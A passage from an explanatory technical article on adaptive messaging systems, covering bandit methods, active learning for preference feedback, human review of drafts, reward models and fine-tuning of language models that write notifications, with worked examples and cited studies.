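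Later theory supports resting a message. Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2021), in *Dynamic Planning and Learning under Recovering Rewards*, studied options whose value drops after use and recovers over time, and proved performance guarantees for policies that repeat each option at regular intervals.

Pausing a message doesn't help if it has gone out of date. *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits* (2020) distinguishes rewards that fall because the system has used an option too often from rewards that fall because of outside events. For example, a tip about walking in the snow loses its value in spring even if nobody has seen it.

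### Late responses and changing tastes

The walking app waits for a deadline before it counts responses. A system that does this keeps choosing messages using old estimates until the deadline, then updates the estimates with a whole batch of results.

Random choice is more useful when the app sends messages in batches. Suppose it must message 1,000 people before it sees any new responses. If their contexts are the same, an upper-confidence-bound rule sends B to all 1,000. Thompson sampling makes a new draw for each person, so it sends B to about 835 and A to about 165, and the next update includes evidence on both. *Smooth Sequential Optimisation with Delayed Feedback* (2021) also recommends Thompson sampling for periodic updates because its choices are random. Upper-confidence-bound rules are still workable, though, and *Delay-Adaptive Learning in Generalized Linear Contextual Bandits* (Blanchet,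 Xu and Zhou, 2020) shows how to adapt both methods to tolerate random delays.

When tastes change, old results mislead, and a simple remedy is to give them less weight over time. If the app multiplies its counts of past opens and failures by 0.98 every night, each result counts half as much after 34 days. Message A's 12 opens and 88 failures would shrink to about 6 and 44 in that time if the app stopped sending it. The estimated rate would hardly change, but the distribution would widen, so Thompson sampling would become more likely to try A again. If tastes have stayed the same, however, the app loses useful data.

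### Few responses per person

One person's responses don't provide enough data for a bandit to choose well among many options. Psychologists have catalogued 93 techniques for changing behaviour, but Hofer and colleagues limited their bandit to four because each extra option substantially increases the data it needs.

A compromise between full pooling and separate learning is to start each person's estimate at the group average and update it with their own responses. If the group opens 30% of comparison messages, the app could give Ines a starting distribution of Beta(6, 14), which has a mean of 30% and carries as much weight as 20 messages. If she opens 5 of her first 8, her distribution becomes Beta(11, 17), with a mean of 39%. Her raw rate would be 63%, but eight messages are too few to trust a rate that high. If she keeps opening messages at that rate, her estimate rises to 56% after 80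 messages in total, because her own record then outweighs the group's.

Twitter found a similar pattern when it set limits on notifications per user. According to Yan, limits set for groups of similar users worked better for less active people, who supply little data, while personal limits worked better for active people.

### Minimum probabilities and the option of silence

As evidence builds up, Thompson sampling may give a weak message a probability close to zero. This is efficient if nothing changes, but the system would be slow to detect that the message had become useful again. It also makes the log less useful for later reweighting, because a single response to a message sent with probability 0.001 would have a weight of 1,000.

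Designers can prevent this by giving every message a minimum probability of being sent. With four messages and a minimum of 5%, the app can calculate each final probability as 0.05 + 0.8 × the original one. Even a message that is certain to be best is then sent only 85% of the time. If the minimum causes 5% of sends to use a message with a 12% open rate instead of one with a 20% open rate, the app loses 0.4 opens per 100 sends.

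Users don't always mind exploration. Several of the nine people whom Hofer and colleagues interviewed valued the changing techniques and said they wouldn't have looked for that variety themselves. But setting a minimum probability for each message guarantees that every message in the set will reach some people, so a team has to remove unacceptable messages beforehand.

Sending nothing can be one of the options, but only if the reward is something that can happen without a message, such as a walk or a visit to the app. A reward based on opening messages is always zero when the app sends nothing. Each message may also need a penalty. In the earlier example, a message at noon raised the share of people who opened the app by 2 percentage points and one at three o'clock raised it by 6. With a penalty equivalent to 3 points per message, the app would send a message at three but not at noon.

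A system can also first decide whether to send anything, then choose the message. Brooks and colleagues assume this first step, and note that their method extends easily to include it. The benefit of not sending often comes weeks later, when a person who might have turned notifications off still has them on. A bandit that scores each decision separately doesn't account for this benefit. O'Brien, Wu and colleagues, in *Is now a good time?*, describe a Twitter system that decided when to send using reinforcement learning, a family of methods that account for how a choice affects later rewards. In a live experiment, the system improved user retention.

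### When a language model writes the text

A bandit needs a fairly short list of options, while a language model can write a practically unlimited number of messages. One way to combine them is to have the bandit choose a strategy and the language model word it. For example, the bandit picks "benefits of walking", and the language model writes a message on that theme using what Ines wrote about her day.

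In the walking study, this design used an explicit rule with known probabilities to choose the technique. The instructions to the language model were also shorter than when the model made the choice, because they didn't have to cover all four kinds.

A language model can write different messages from the same strategy. One text about the benefits of walking may be warm and specific, while the next is dull. A standard bandit records both results under the same strategy, so it learns only how the strategy does on average. If the team switches to another language model, even that average may no longer apply.

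Brooks and colleagues designed an algorithm, GAMBITTS, that learns from the text itself. It converts each message into a short list of numbers representing its content and style. It then uses two models, one to predict what kind of text each instruction to the language model will produce and one to predict how people respond to text with given features. To choose an instruction, the algorithm draws a plausible version of each model, averages the predicted reward over the texts each instruction might produce, and picks the instruction with the highest average.

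This lets the system learn about several instructions from one response. If Ines likes a warm message about the benefits of walking, the system can raise its estimate for any instruction that tends to produce warm messages. The team can also learn what each instruction produces by running the language model thousands of times without sending any messages. The method may perform worse if the numbers don't reflect something people respond to, such as humour. Brooks and colleagues tested the algorithm in simulations, not on real users.

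In this design, the logged propensity is the probability that the system chose the instruction, not the probability that it sent those exact words. The log can therefore be used to estimate what would happen if the system always chose "benefits of walking", but not what would happen if it always sent one particular sentence.

In the other main design, the language model supplies new options and the bandit chooses among the finished texts. Lee, Samson and colleagues (2026), in *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing*, describe a system that Meta uses for advertising texts:

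1. A language model writes five variants of a text that a person wrote.
2. A ranking model, which learned from past experiments, puts them in order.
3. The language model sees the ranking and writes five more, and the ranking model orders all ten.
4. The process runs many times in parallel, and people review the top text from each run.
5. The approved texts go into a live test. The first batch of users sees every text equally often, and after that Beta-Bernoulli Thompson sampling divides the traffic.

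The ranking model helps to fill the list but does not pick the winner, because the text it ranks first can do poorly with real users. In one of Meta's tests, that text finished 43rd out of 50, but the model's top 30 included five of the six texts that beat the best human-written one.

A language model can also take on other parts of the bandit's work. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) lists designs in which the model turns free text into context, translates a goal stated in words into a reward, or provides the starting estimates. The survey calls for ways to balance these estimates against live data, since they may become inaccurate when conditions change. *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* (2026) proposes a pipeline in which a language model drafts four to eight candidates, filters remove false or prohibited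 claims, a reward model scores the rest, and the bandit decides only when to send the message.

A language model can easily write more texts, but each one must be sent many times to estimate how well it works. With 50 texts and 200 sends of each, a first batch takes 10,000 messages, and an open rate of 12% would still have a sampling error of about 2.3 percentage points. A large platform can easily send that many. The walking study collected 941 ratings in four weeks, which would have given each of 50 texts about 19.

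## How active learning chooses which messages to ask people about

A bandit learns only from the messages it sends, so its experiments can leave users with worse messages. An adaptive messaging system can also learn by asking people about drafts without sending them. The walking app could ask Ines which of two drafts she prefers, or ask a staff psychologist whether a draft is sound. Active learning means choosing which items people judge so that the model learns as much as possible from each judgement.

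People have limited time to answer questions, so a team might be able to ask only 200 a week, with tens of thousands of drafts to choose from. Because the system doesn't have to send the drafts it asks about, it can choose one it expects to be poor if the answer would improve its predictions for many other drafts.

Getting good answers from people is expensive. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of a book on training language models with human feedback, Lambert puts the price of a fairly small contract for comparisons made by people at about $500,000. A typical contract runs for six weeks, and teams often throw away much of the early data because its quality is poor.

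Most research on the subject uses paired comparisons, in which a person sees two texts and picks the better one. A reward model gives each text a score, and the Bradley-Terry model turns the two scores into a probability:

chance that a person prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives A a 73% chance.

### What makes a question informative

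The simplest rule, uncertainty sampling, selects the pair whose predicted probability is closest to 50%. It needs only one model, but it doesn't distinguish between pairs the model has learned too little about and pairs where it has learned that people are evenly split. Another answer helps only with the first kind.

People often disagree when asked the same question. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, simulated human raters with a model trained on real human choices. In their simulation, two answers to the same question matched about 62% of the time on average, compared with 50% for coin tosses.

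Training several reward models helps to distinguish uncertainty caused by too little data from uncertainty caused by noisy feedback. If the models start from different random settings and learn from the same data, their predictions tend to converge where the data are sufficient and differ elsewhere. The system can then ask people about the pair of messages on which the models disagree most.

Expected information gain measures this disagreement in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If the probability of an answer is p, the uncertainty is:

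H(p) = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

This equals 1 bit at 50% and 0.47 bits at 10% or 90%. The value of a question is then:

expected information = uncertainty of the average prediction − average uncertainty of the individual predictions

The first term measures all the uncertainty about what the person will answer. The second measures the noise in people's taste, which would remain even if the team knew which model was right. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) applies this criterion, known as BALD, to paired comparisons.

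Suppose the walking app has three reward models and is considering three questions.

| Drafts A and B | Predicted chance that A wins | Uncertainty of the average | Average uncertainty | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two similar jokes | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 bit | 1.00 bit | 0 bits |
| A joke and a health fact | 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 1.00 bit | 0.65 bits | 0.35 bits |
| A short tip and a long one | 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.88 bits | 0.78 bits | 0.10 bits |

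Uncertainty sampling ranks the first two questions equally and the third last. But the models make the same prediction for the two jokes, an even split, so an answer would not help the team decide which model to trust.

The second question distinguishes between the models. If all three start equally credible and the person picks the joke, the app multiplies each model's credibility by the probability that model gave to that answer, then rescales the results to total 100%. The three models end up at 7%, 33% and 60%. After any answer to the first question, each model's credibility would still be one third.

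The calculation depends on the models being different enough. Three models that share their training data and design can all give the same wrong estimate of 50%, and the formula would still give zero. To make the models differ, Dwaracherla and colleagues used ten small networks and kept each one close to its own random starting point during training. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, attached 100 such networks to one language model, which increased its size by less than 5%.

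In one example of what this selects, Asghari and colleagues asked a model whether the sentiment of a remark about getting water from food was positive or negative. Of sixteen candidate replies, the most informative pair to ask about was "positive" and "Neutral," and the least informative was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment."

### Choosing a batch of questions

A team usually sends out many questions before it sees any answers. If the system picks the 50 highest-scoring pairs, they may all test the same thing, such as whether people like jokes. After the first few answers, the rest would add little.

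One remedy is to score the batch as a whole. BatchBALD, for example, estimates how much information the answers would provide together. The coreset method instead searches for a small set of questions that would train nearly the same model as the full pool would.

D-optimal design, a method from classical statistics, also scores whole batches. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) adapted it to paired comparisons in *Reviving The Classics*. The information each question adds depends on how much the two texts differ and on p × (1 − p), where p is the predicted chance that text A wins. That product is largest when p is 50%. Shen and colleagues compare a question whose answer is easy to predict to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player.

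Suppose, for example, that texts differ only in humour and brevity, each question varies one of these by one unit, and every prediction is 50%. Each question then adds 0.25 to the total for the feature it tests. The batch's score is a determinant, which in this case equals the product of the two totals.

| Batch of two questions | Humour | Brevity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both test humour | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
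| One tests humour, one tests brevity | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |

The product is zero if the batch ignores a feature, so the rule favours variety. Shen and colleagues compared eight selection rules on two datasets and three language models, and found that two rules from classical design performed best and most consistently. Zhao and Jun (2026) argue in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* that classical rules don't suit the structure of preference data, and report that their own algorithms needed fewer answers.

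A selection rule can also favour a feature by accident. *ActiveDPO* (2025) scores each question by how strongly it would change the language model. Long responses tend to produce bigger changes, so without a correction the rule would keep choosing questions about long responses.

### Tests on language models

Dwaracherla and colleagues gave early evidence that choosing comparisons well could greatly reduce the amount of feedback needed. For each prompt, a small language model wrote 100 responses, and a selection rule picked two of them for a simulated rater to compare. The rater's choices trained a reward model, which then chose the best of 100 responses to each new prompt.

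The best rule was double Thompson sampling, which draws two plausible versions of the reward model and asks people to compare the response that each one scores highest. It needed about a tenth as many comparisons to reach the level that random pairs reached after 30,000. Another rule, infomax, picked the pair on which plausible versions of the model disagreed most. It did very well at first but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it kept choosing pairs that were informative, whether or not the information would help to find good responses. For instance, it might keep refining the score of a response that earlier answers had shown to be bad.

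In the same month, Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, tested a rule nearly opposite to uncertainty sampling. They asked GPT-4 about the pairs on which the model predicted the clearest winner. When such a prediction is wrong, correcting it changes the model a great deal. The models they trained had about 800 million parameters.

On film reviews, after 768 answers, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's text to the original model's 88% of the time when questions were chosen at random and 90% when they were chosen by this rule. Also favouring prompts on which the model's own output varied most raised the figure to 92%. On summaries of Reddit posts, after 512 answers, the trained model beat human-written summaries 56% of the time with random questions and 60% with the rule. Choosing prompts only by how much the output varied gave 89%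 on film reviews and 58% on summaries, close to the results with random questions.

In larger experiments in 2026, Asghari and colleagues trained a model with 9 billion parameters on up to 200,000 prompts, again with simulated raters. With fewer than 20,000 answers, their method matched a standard method that used 200,000. Part of this tenfold reduction came from updating the language model after every 64 answers and asking about its latest responses, whereas the standard method collected all its answers about the original model's responses. A version that made these updates but chose pairs at random also did much better than the standard method, and choosing pairs by disagreement improved on it further. The paper also projects a thousandfold reduction at a million answers, but this is extrapolated from the fitted curves.

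Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, came to a different conclusion about the earlier rules. They had 30 language models answer each prompt, used various rules to choose two of the answers, and asked an AI judge to compare them. They then used the results to train a language model directly and, separately, to train a reward model. The table shows the improvement in benchmark scores over the untrained starting model.

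| Rule for choosing the two answers | Language model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain comparison (infomax) | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| One answer that may be best, one that may be worst | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | 0.120 | 0.339 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.008 for language models and 0.02 for reward models as insignificant. By that standard, infomax was no better than random for the reward model and clearly worse for the language model. With the two rules that favour large gaps, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons produced a better language model than 60,000 chosen at random.

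Double Thompson sampling often picked two strong responses. Such pairs suit a reward model used only to find the best of 100 responses, as in the test by Dwaracherla and colleagues. A language model learns less from them, because the preferred response is barely better than the rejected one. A pair with a large gap in quality shows more clearly what to imitate and what to avoid, even if the judge's choice is easy to predict and so carries little information by the formula above. A messaging team therefore has to decide how it will use the feedback before it chooses a selection rule.

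*Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026) uses the same method to choose which two language models to compare next, so that a team can rank the models with fewer judgements.

### When random questions do as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule like that of Muldrew and colleagues on four newer models with up to 7 billion parameters. The tests covered harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions, and used several AI judges. The rule gave no consistent improvement over random choice, and each round of choosing and training took about 20 times as long.

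Oh and colleagues' explanation is that the newer models already contain most of the knowledge they need, so feedback mainly adjusts their style. Their responses are also varied and relevant enough that almost any pair is useful. Active choice did help one fragile model, Gemma-2B, in the harmlessness test. With random questions and one of the judges, its accuracy on general benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 points because training went badly wrong in some runs, but with active choice it held steady. Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule, and they leave open whether the result holds for much larger models.

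Choosing questions actively also helps little at the very start, when the model knows nothing about people's preferences. In the study by Muldrew and colleagues, all the rules performed about equally after the first 128 answers. *ActiveDPO* notes that selection methods should also perform alike on very noisy data, since even a well-chosen question then gets an unreliable answer.

Whether the extra computing is worthwhile depends on who answers. A twentyfold increase in computing time may be acceptable if each answer takes a doctor ten minutes, but not if an AI judge replies in a second. A messaging team can test this by choosing half its questions at random for a few weeks, then comparing the models trained on each half against a separate set of answers.

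Software supplied the answers in all five of these experiments, from Dwaracherla and colleagues to Oh and colleagues, whereas real users may get bored, skip questions or change their minds. Tests on stored human answers, such as Zhao and Jun's, use real preferences but can't show whether people would have put up with the questions. None of this research tested active choice in a deployed messaging system, so the tenfold savings are a reason to try it, but a deployed system may not achieve them.

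### Learning one person's taste from a few questions

Only Ines can tell the system what she likes, but learning her taste from scratch would take far too many questions. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) found that a reward model trained on a single user's answers needed more than 500 comparisons to reach full performance.

Their method, PReF, assumes that people's tastes are different mixtures of a few shared dimensions. It calculates a person's score for a text as:

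score = (weight 1 × dimension 1) + (weight 2 × dimension 2) + ...

Each person has their own weights on a shared set of dimensions. Suppose the dimensions are humour and brevity, and Ines has a weight of 2 for humour and −1 for brevity. For her, a short joke rated 1 on both dimensions gets a score of 2 − 1 = 1. A long, serious text rated 0 on both gets a score of 0, so under the model, she has a 73% chance of preferring the joke. Somebody with weights of −1 and 1 would be equally likely to pick either.

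The system learns the dimensions beforehand from many users who have judged the same pairs of texts. Nobody has to name them, although GPT-4 later labelled some, for example "Informal vs. Formal". For a new user, the system estimates only the weights, usually six or eight. More dimensions can describe taste in finer detail, but they take more answers to estimate. In one test with 40 answers per user, using more than six dimensions helped little.

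For each question, PReF finds the combination of dimensions whose weight is most uncertain and generates two texts that differ along it. It tracks the same p × (1 − p) information as D-optimal design. Suppose each dimension starts with a total information of 0.02, and Ines has answered three questions that compared a funny text with a serious one, each with a predicted probability of 50%. The total for humour is now 0.02 + 3 × 0.25 = 0.77, while the total for brevity is still 0.02. Uncertainty about a weight is inversely proportional to the square root of its total, so it is about six times as large for brevity. The next question should therefore offer a short text and a long one that are equally funny.

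In simulations, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones. Shenfeld and colleagues also ran a test with 28 volunteers, although their breakdown of the results covers 25. Each volunteer answered 15 questions, then made 15 choices between a standard GPT-4o reply and a personalised revision of it. The personalised replies won 67% of the time (95% interval: 57% to 77%). Some people nearly always preferred them, while others were close to indifferent.

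This is rare evidence from real people, but the volunteers were graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT. They all got questions chosen by active learning, so the test can't show whether random questions would have worked as well. It also measured their immediate preferences, not whether they acted on the advice.

*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) separated these effects in a simulation. Its system, CAPE, asks users directly about their preferences, such as how much they want a conversational tone on a scale from 1 to 5. It has learned from other users' data which preferences tend to go together. If a user rates conversational tone 1, CAPE raises its estimate that they want formal definitions and asks about that next, whereas if they rate it 5, it asks about humour.

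CAPE could ask the user five questions before a language model wrote its reply. On a scale where 0 is a reply written knowing nothing about the user and 100 is one written knowing everything, the replies averaged about 81 across four subjects. That was only about five points higher than replies based on the average user's preferences, which averaged about 76 without asking any questions.

Most of that gain came from the links between preferences. When the researchers removed them, further questions barely improved on the population average. With them, five adaptive questions closed 24% of the gap to a fully informed reply, and five random ones closed 21%. Adaptive choice saved each user one question. A messaging team with a small budget would probably do better to learn which preferences tend to occur together before it refines the order of its questions.

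### The burden of being asked

Questions take up people's attention, and poor ones can make replies worse. Bose and colleagues cite an evaluation in which 29% of leading models' attempts to find out a user's preferences led to a worse reply than a generic one. Irrelevant questions are common because people care about few things. In the data Bose and colleagues used, each task had 20 to 30 possible preferences, but the average user cared about only two to four. In one medical example, a system trained by trial and error asked eight users with different preferences the same first three questions, none of which concerned anything they cared about.

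An app can limit the burden by spreading questions across its users. If a team needs 200 answers a week about its shared model and has 10,000 users, it has to ask each person only about once a year. It can't do this with questions about one person's tastes. Fifteen comparisons at one a week would take Ines more than three months, by which time her tastes may have changed.

Choosing questions only by their expected information also sends far more of them to users with unusual tastes, who are the hardest to predict. A team can prevent this by capping the number of questions per person and asking only when the expected information exceeds a minimum. If many people still ignore the questions, selective response distorts the answers just as it distorts ratings.

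Informative questions can also be tiring to answer. Lambert shows a comparison that ChatGPT once offered between two replies with very similar content. A user who has to read two long texts to find a small difference may pick one at random. Letting users call a tie, as the public comparison site Arena does, at least keeps such guesses out of the data.

### Which drafts a human reviewer should see

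Unlike asking users, having staff review drafts can stop a bad message before anyone receives it. An app that writes thousands of messages a day can't have staff read them all, so it needs a rule for choosing which drafts to hold back for review.

Choosing messages by uncertainty alone is a poor rule because it ignores how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose a review costs $2. A draft about blood pressure pills has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the team values the possible harm at $1,000, so the expected cost of sending it without review is $10. A cheerful reminder has a 30% chance of annoying Ines, and the team values that harm at perhaps $1, so the expected cost is $0.30. The app should hold the first draft for review and send the second, even though the outcome of the second is much less certain. A team may prefer to require review for some subjects, such as changes of dose, whatever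 the estimate.

The estimated chance of error comes from a model, which can be wrong even when its confidence is high. Muldrew and colleagues asked about pairs with a clear predicted winner and found many where the prediction was wrong. A reviewer who sees only uncertain drafts would miss such errors, but checking a small random sample of the drafts the system rates as safe can reveal them.

The model may learn little from the drafts that most need review. After reviewers have corrected the same dosage mistake a hundred times, the model learns almost nothing from the next correction, but someone still has to catch the mistake. A team can set aside part of its reviewers' time for safety and part for learning, so that neither takes up all of it.

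The system can also choose whom to ask. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes methods that score each combination of question and reviewer, because reviewers differ in expertise and reliability. For example, a pharmacist is better qualified than a copywriter to check a dose, but the copywriter may be better at judging a subject line. Questions about what recipients like still need answers from the recipients themselves.

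### Why the answers are not a random sample

If a system asks people mostly about difficult drafts, their answers will make its messages look worse than they are. Suppose an app has written 10,000 drafts. It is unsure about 1,000 of them, of which half are acceptable, and confident about the other 9,000, of which 95% are acceptable. Overall, 90.5% are acceptable. The system sends reviewers 160 of the drafts it is unsure about and 40 of the rest. They accept 80 from the first group and 38 from the second, or 59% of the drafts they review.

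If the team recorded the probability of selecting each draft, it can correct this with the same method that analysts apply to a bandit's propensities.

| | Drafts | Reviewed | Accepted | Weight per review | Estimated acceptable drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | 1,000 | 160 | 80 | 6.25 | 500 |
| Confident | 9,000 | 40 | 38 | 225 | 8,550 |

The total is 9,050 out of 10,000, or 90.5%. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (2008) built such weights into the learning method. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) explains that the correction can be exact because the selection probabilities are known.

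As with propensities, large weights make the estimate imprecise. For example, one more rejection among the high-confidence drafts would lower it to 88.3%. The correction also fails if the system always picks the 200 drafts with the highest scores, because the others then have no chance of being selected.

Correcting the bias isn't always best for training. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) found that correcting it with weights usually gave better statistical estimates, but that leaving it uncorrected could help large neural networks trained on little data handle new cases. A team can train on the actively chosen answers without weights if that works better, and measure quality on a separate random sample.

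Actively chosen answers may also lose value when the team replaces its language model. *ActiveDPO* reports training each of two language models on several selections of the same data, and concludes that the best selection depends on the model. Questions that exposed the old model's mistakes may cover things the new one already gets right. A random sample doesn't depend on either model's weaknesses, so the team can reuse it to judge both on the same drafts.

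## How feedback changes the model that writes the messages

When a language model writes the messages, a team can use feedback to improve them in four main ways, listed here from the shallowest change to the deepest.

| Method | What changes | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Past messages and ratings in the prompt | The text the model reads before it writes | The user's own history |
| Best of several drafts | Which draft the system sends | A reward model, and several drafts per message |
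| Fine-tuning on successful messages | The model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it writes | Thousands of good examples |
| Reinforcement learning | The parameters, often by more | A reward model the team can trust on new kinds of text |

### Feedback in the prompt

One method in the walking study added each user's recent messages and ratings to the prompt. This method needs no training, so a rating that Ines gives this evening can affect tomorrow's message, and the team can undo the effect by deleting the rating from the prompt.

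The walking study could not detect a benefit. *Learning from Natural Language Feedback for Personalized Question Answering* (Salemi and Zamani, 2026) found a small benefit on 2,830 test questions. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how well it covered the points the asker cared about. Answers averaged 0.416 with no personal information in the prompt and 0.428 with the asker's own earlier posts. The average fell to 0.347 when the prompt instead contained the posts of a randomly chosen stranger. An app that confuses two people who share a phone may therefore write worse messages than one that keeps no history.

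Hong and Li (2026), in *Personalized Language Models for One-to-Many Private Communications*, tried a more elaborate version on private email. Their system, TRACE, drafts replies in a user's name, and its feedback is the reply that the user really wrote. For each incoming email, TRACE:

1. finds up to three similar past exchanges, with the same contact if possible;
2. adds notes on the words the user favours in general, the words they use mainly with this contact, and how their style with this contact has been changing;
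3. has the language model write a draft, then uses a small learned rule to keep it, edit it lightly or start again;
4. adds the real reply to the history once it arrives, and updates the rule according to whether its revision brought the draft closer to the user's style.

The notes are specific to each contact because people's writing style changes with one contact at a time. A user may become brief with a close colleague but stay formal with a client, and a single profile would apply the new brevity to both.

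Hong and Li used 1,020 pairs of emails and replies from eight people at the former energy company Enron, and tested TRACE on 216 of these pairs. They measured the average squared difference between the draft and the real reply on 20 features of style. The error was 0.096 when the model saw only the incoming email, 0.051 when it also saw past exchanges, and 0.043 with all of TRACE. Most of the improvement therefore came from showing the model past exchanges. The other parts together cut the remaining error by 15%, but removing parts one at a time made no statistically significant difference.

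The test replayed old correspondence, so nobody read the drafts. In a live system, a busy user might send a mediocre draft unchanged, and TRACE would then learn from its own writing as if it were the user's.

### Training a reward model

A team that wants to judge drafts before anyone has reacted to them needs a reward model. The training data are often pairs, such as two subject lines for the same email, with a record of which one got more clicks. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded winners as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula, which means reducing this loss:

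loss = −log(1 / (1 + e^−(score of winner − score of loser)))

With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.13 if the winner scores two points more than the loser, 0.69 if they score the same, and 2.13 if the winner scores two points less. Pairs in which the loser scores much higher than the winner therefore have the most influence on training.

Many reactions don't come in pairs. For a yes-or-no reaction such as a click, the team can train a classifier, which turns each text's score into a probability p = 1 / (1 + e^−score). If s is 1 when the person clicks and 0 when they don't, then:

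loss = −s × log(p) − (1 − s) × log(1 − p)

If the classifier gives a message an 80% chance of a click, the loss is 0.22 when the person clicks and 1.61 when they don't. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) used this loss at Meta for classifiers that predicted how people would react to AI characters in Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. One classifier estimated whether the user would continue chatting within ten minutes.

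A classifier can easily attribute clicks to a message's wording when they have another cause. At the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, a notification about a popular creator gets clicks even if the text is dull. *PushGen* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) therefore trained on pairs of notifications for the same video, so that the creator's popularity cancelled out. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that training on pairs produced a model better at ranking similar ads.

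Even with good data, these models are often wrong. The one that Jiang and colleagues trained on 7 million pairs of ads picked the winner in about 57% of new pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing. The Kuaishou model was right 74% of the time. It did better when the two click rates were far apart, so part of the gap in accuracy between the two models may come from how hard the pairs were.

### Sending the best of several drafts

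In best-of-several selection, also called best-of-N or rejection sampling, the language model writes a few drafts, the reward model scores them, and the system sends the one with the highest score. The language model's parameters don't change, so a team can use this method with a model it only rents.

An early deployment at the neighbourhood network Nextdoor showed how much the selection step can matter. Nextdoor emailed people one post at a time and used the post's first few words as the subject line. *Let AI Entertain You* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes Nextdoor's attempts to improve these subject lines with ChatGPT. The table compares each attempt with the old subject lines.

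| Subject lines | Change in sessions |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT writes a new line | −6.5% |
| ChatGPT extracts the most interesting part of the post | −2.8% |
| A reward model picks either the extracted line or the post's first words | +1% |

Better prompting thus reduced the loss but did not beat the post's own opening. The third version also raised weekly active users by 0.4%. In one example from the paper, an email about a petition on backyard chickens, ChatGPT's line got only 56% as many clicks as the original, but the average effect was much smaller.

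To train the reward model, Nextdoor sent each post to two groups of users, with a different kind of subject line for each group. It excluded posts with fewer than 300 sends and posts where the two click rates were within 10% of each other. About 50,000 examples remained, and the best model identified the subject line with the higher click rate 67% of the time.

The reward model chose ChatGPT's subject line fairly rarely. It picked that line in only 37% of the cases where it was better, and was right 67% of the times it did so. Choosing it rarely suited the task, because missing a better line left the email no worse than before, while choosing a bad one would have lost clicks. ChatGPT helped most when a post's first words didn't show what the post was about. For a post that opened "Good morning neighbors", the winning line was about a boyfriend who had left and taken the only car.

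When a reward model chooses which draft to send, giving it more drafts increases the influence of its preferences, including mistaken ones. Suppose a language model opens 10% of its drafts with a teasing question, and the reward model always gives those drafts the top score. With two drafts per message, 19% of the messages sent open with a teasing question. That share rises to 41% with five drafts and 88% with twenty. At Nextdoor, choosing from five ChatGPT drafts raised the average reward score by 42% over a single draft. A live test found no promising further gain in engagement, though Zeng and colleagues suspect that noise from the test's set-up hid one.

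### Fine-tuning on successful messages

Selection requires extra computing for every message and does not improve the language model's drafting. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on chosen examples so that it writes more like them.

The results depend heavily on the training examples. Nextdoor fine-tuned a small model on its winning subject lines, about 60% of which were just the first words of a post. The reward model scored the new model's line at least as high as the post's first words 84% of the time, but 72% of those lines were identical to the first words. The model had mostly learned to copy, and Nextdoor kept using ordinary ChatGPT.

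Kuaishou had more data and filtered it more strictly. Bie and colleagues kept about 70,000 of millions of past notifications. Each notification had to have been clicked by more than 0.6% of recipients and strongly disliked by fewer than 1%. Of the views that followed a click, fewer than 40% could be very short and more than half had to be long. Within each topic, the team dropped the weakest fifth on these measures so that popular topics didn't crowd out the rest.

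A large language model then labelled each notification with a style, such as suspense, emotion or practical advice. The fine-tuned model learned to write in whichever style was given in the prompt, so the reward model had a varied set of drafts to choose from. The reward model scored the new text above the existing text for 44% of videos before fine-tuning and 83% after.

In a live test, clicks on the replaced notifications rose by 14.08%, while Kuaishou's daily active users rose by 0.067%. *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* attributes the large gain in clicks to an underdeveloped starting point, and contrasts it with a 1.8% gain at the delivery company DoorDash, which had already optimised its system. That explanation fits Kuaishou poorly, because its earlier notifications came from a language model with 671 billion parameters that looked up relevant information before writing.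 The new model had only 8 billion parameters.

### Learning from written criticism

Written criticism, which can specify what to change, can also serve as training data. The method that Salemi and Zamani developed, VAC, works in four steps:

1. A language model answers a question using the asker's earlier posts.
2. A second model reads the answer, along with the asker's own detailed account of what they wanted, and writes a criticism.
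3. The first model revises its answer.
4. Fine-tuning teaches it to write the revised answer straight away, so it needs no criticism once it is in use.

Someone asked when their turkey stock would be ready. The criticism was that the answer should include clear signs of readiness and cooking times for different bones, and the revised answer included both. The critic also improves through training, which favours whichever of its 16 criticisms of each answer led to the best revision.

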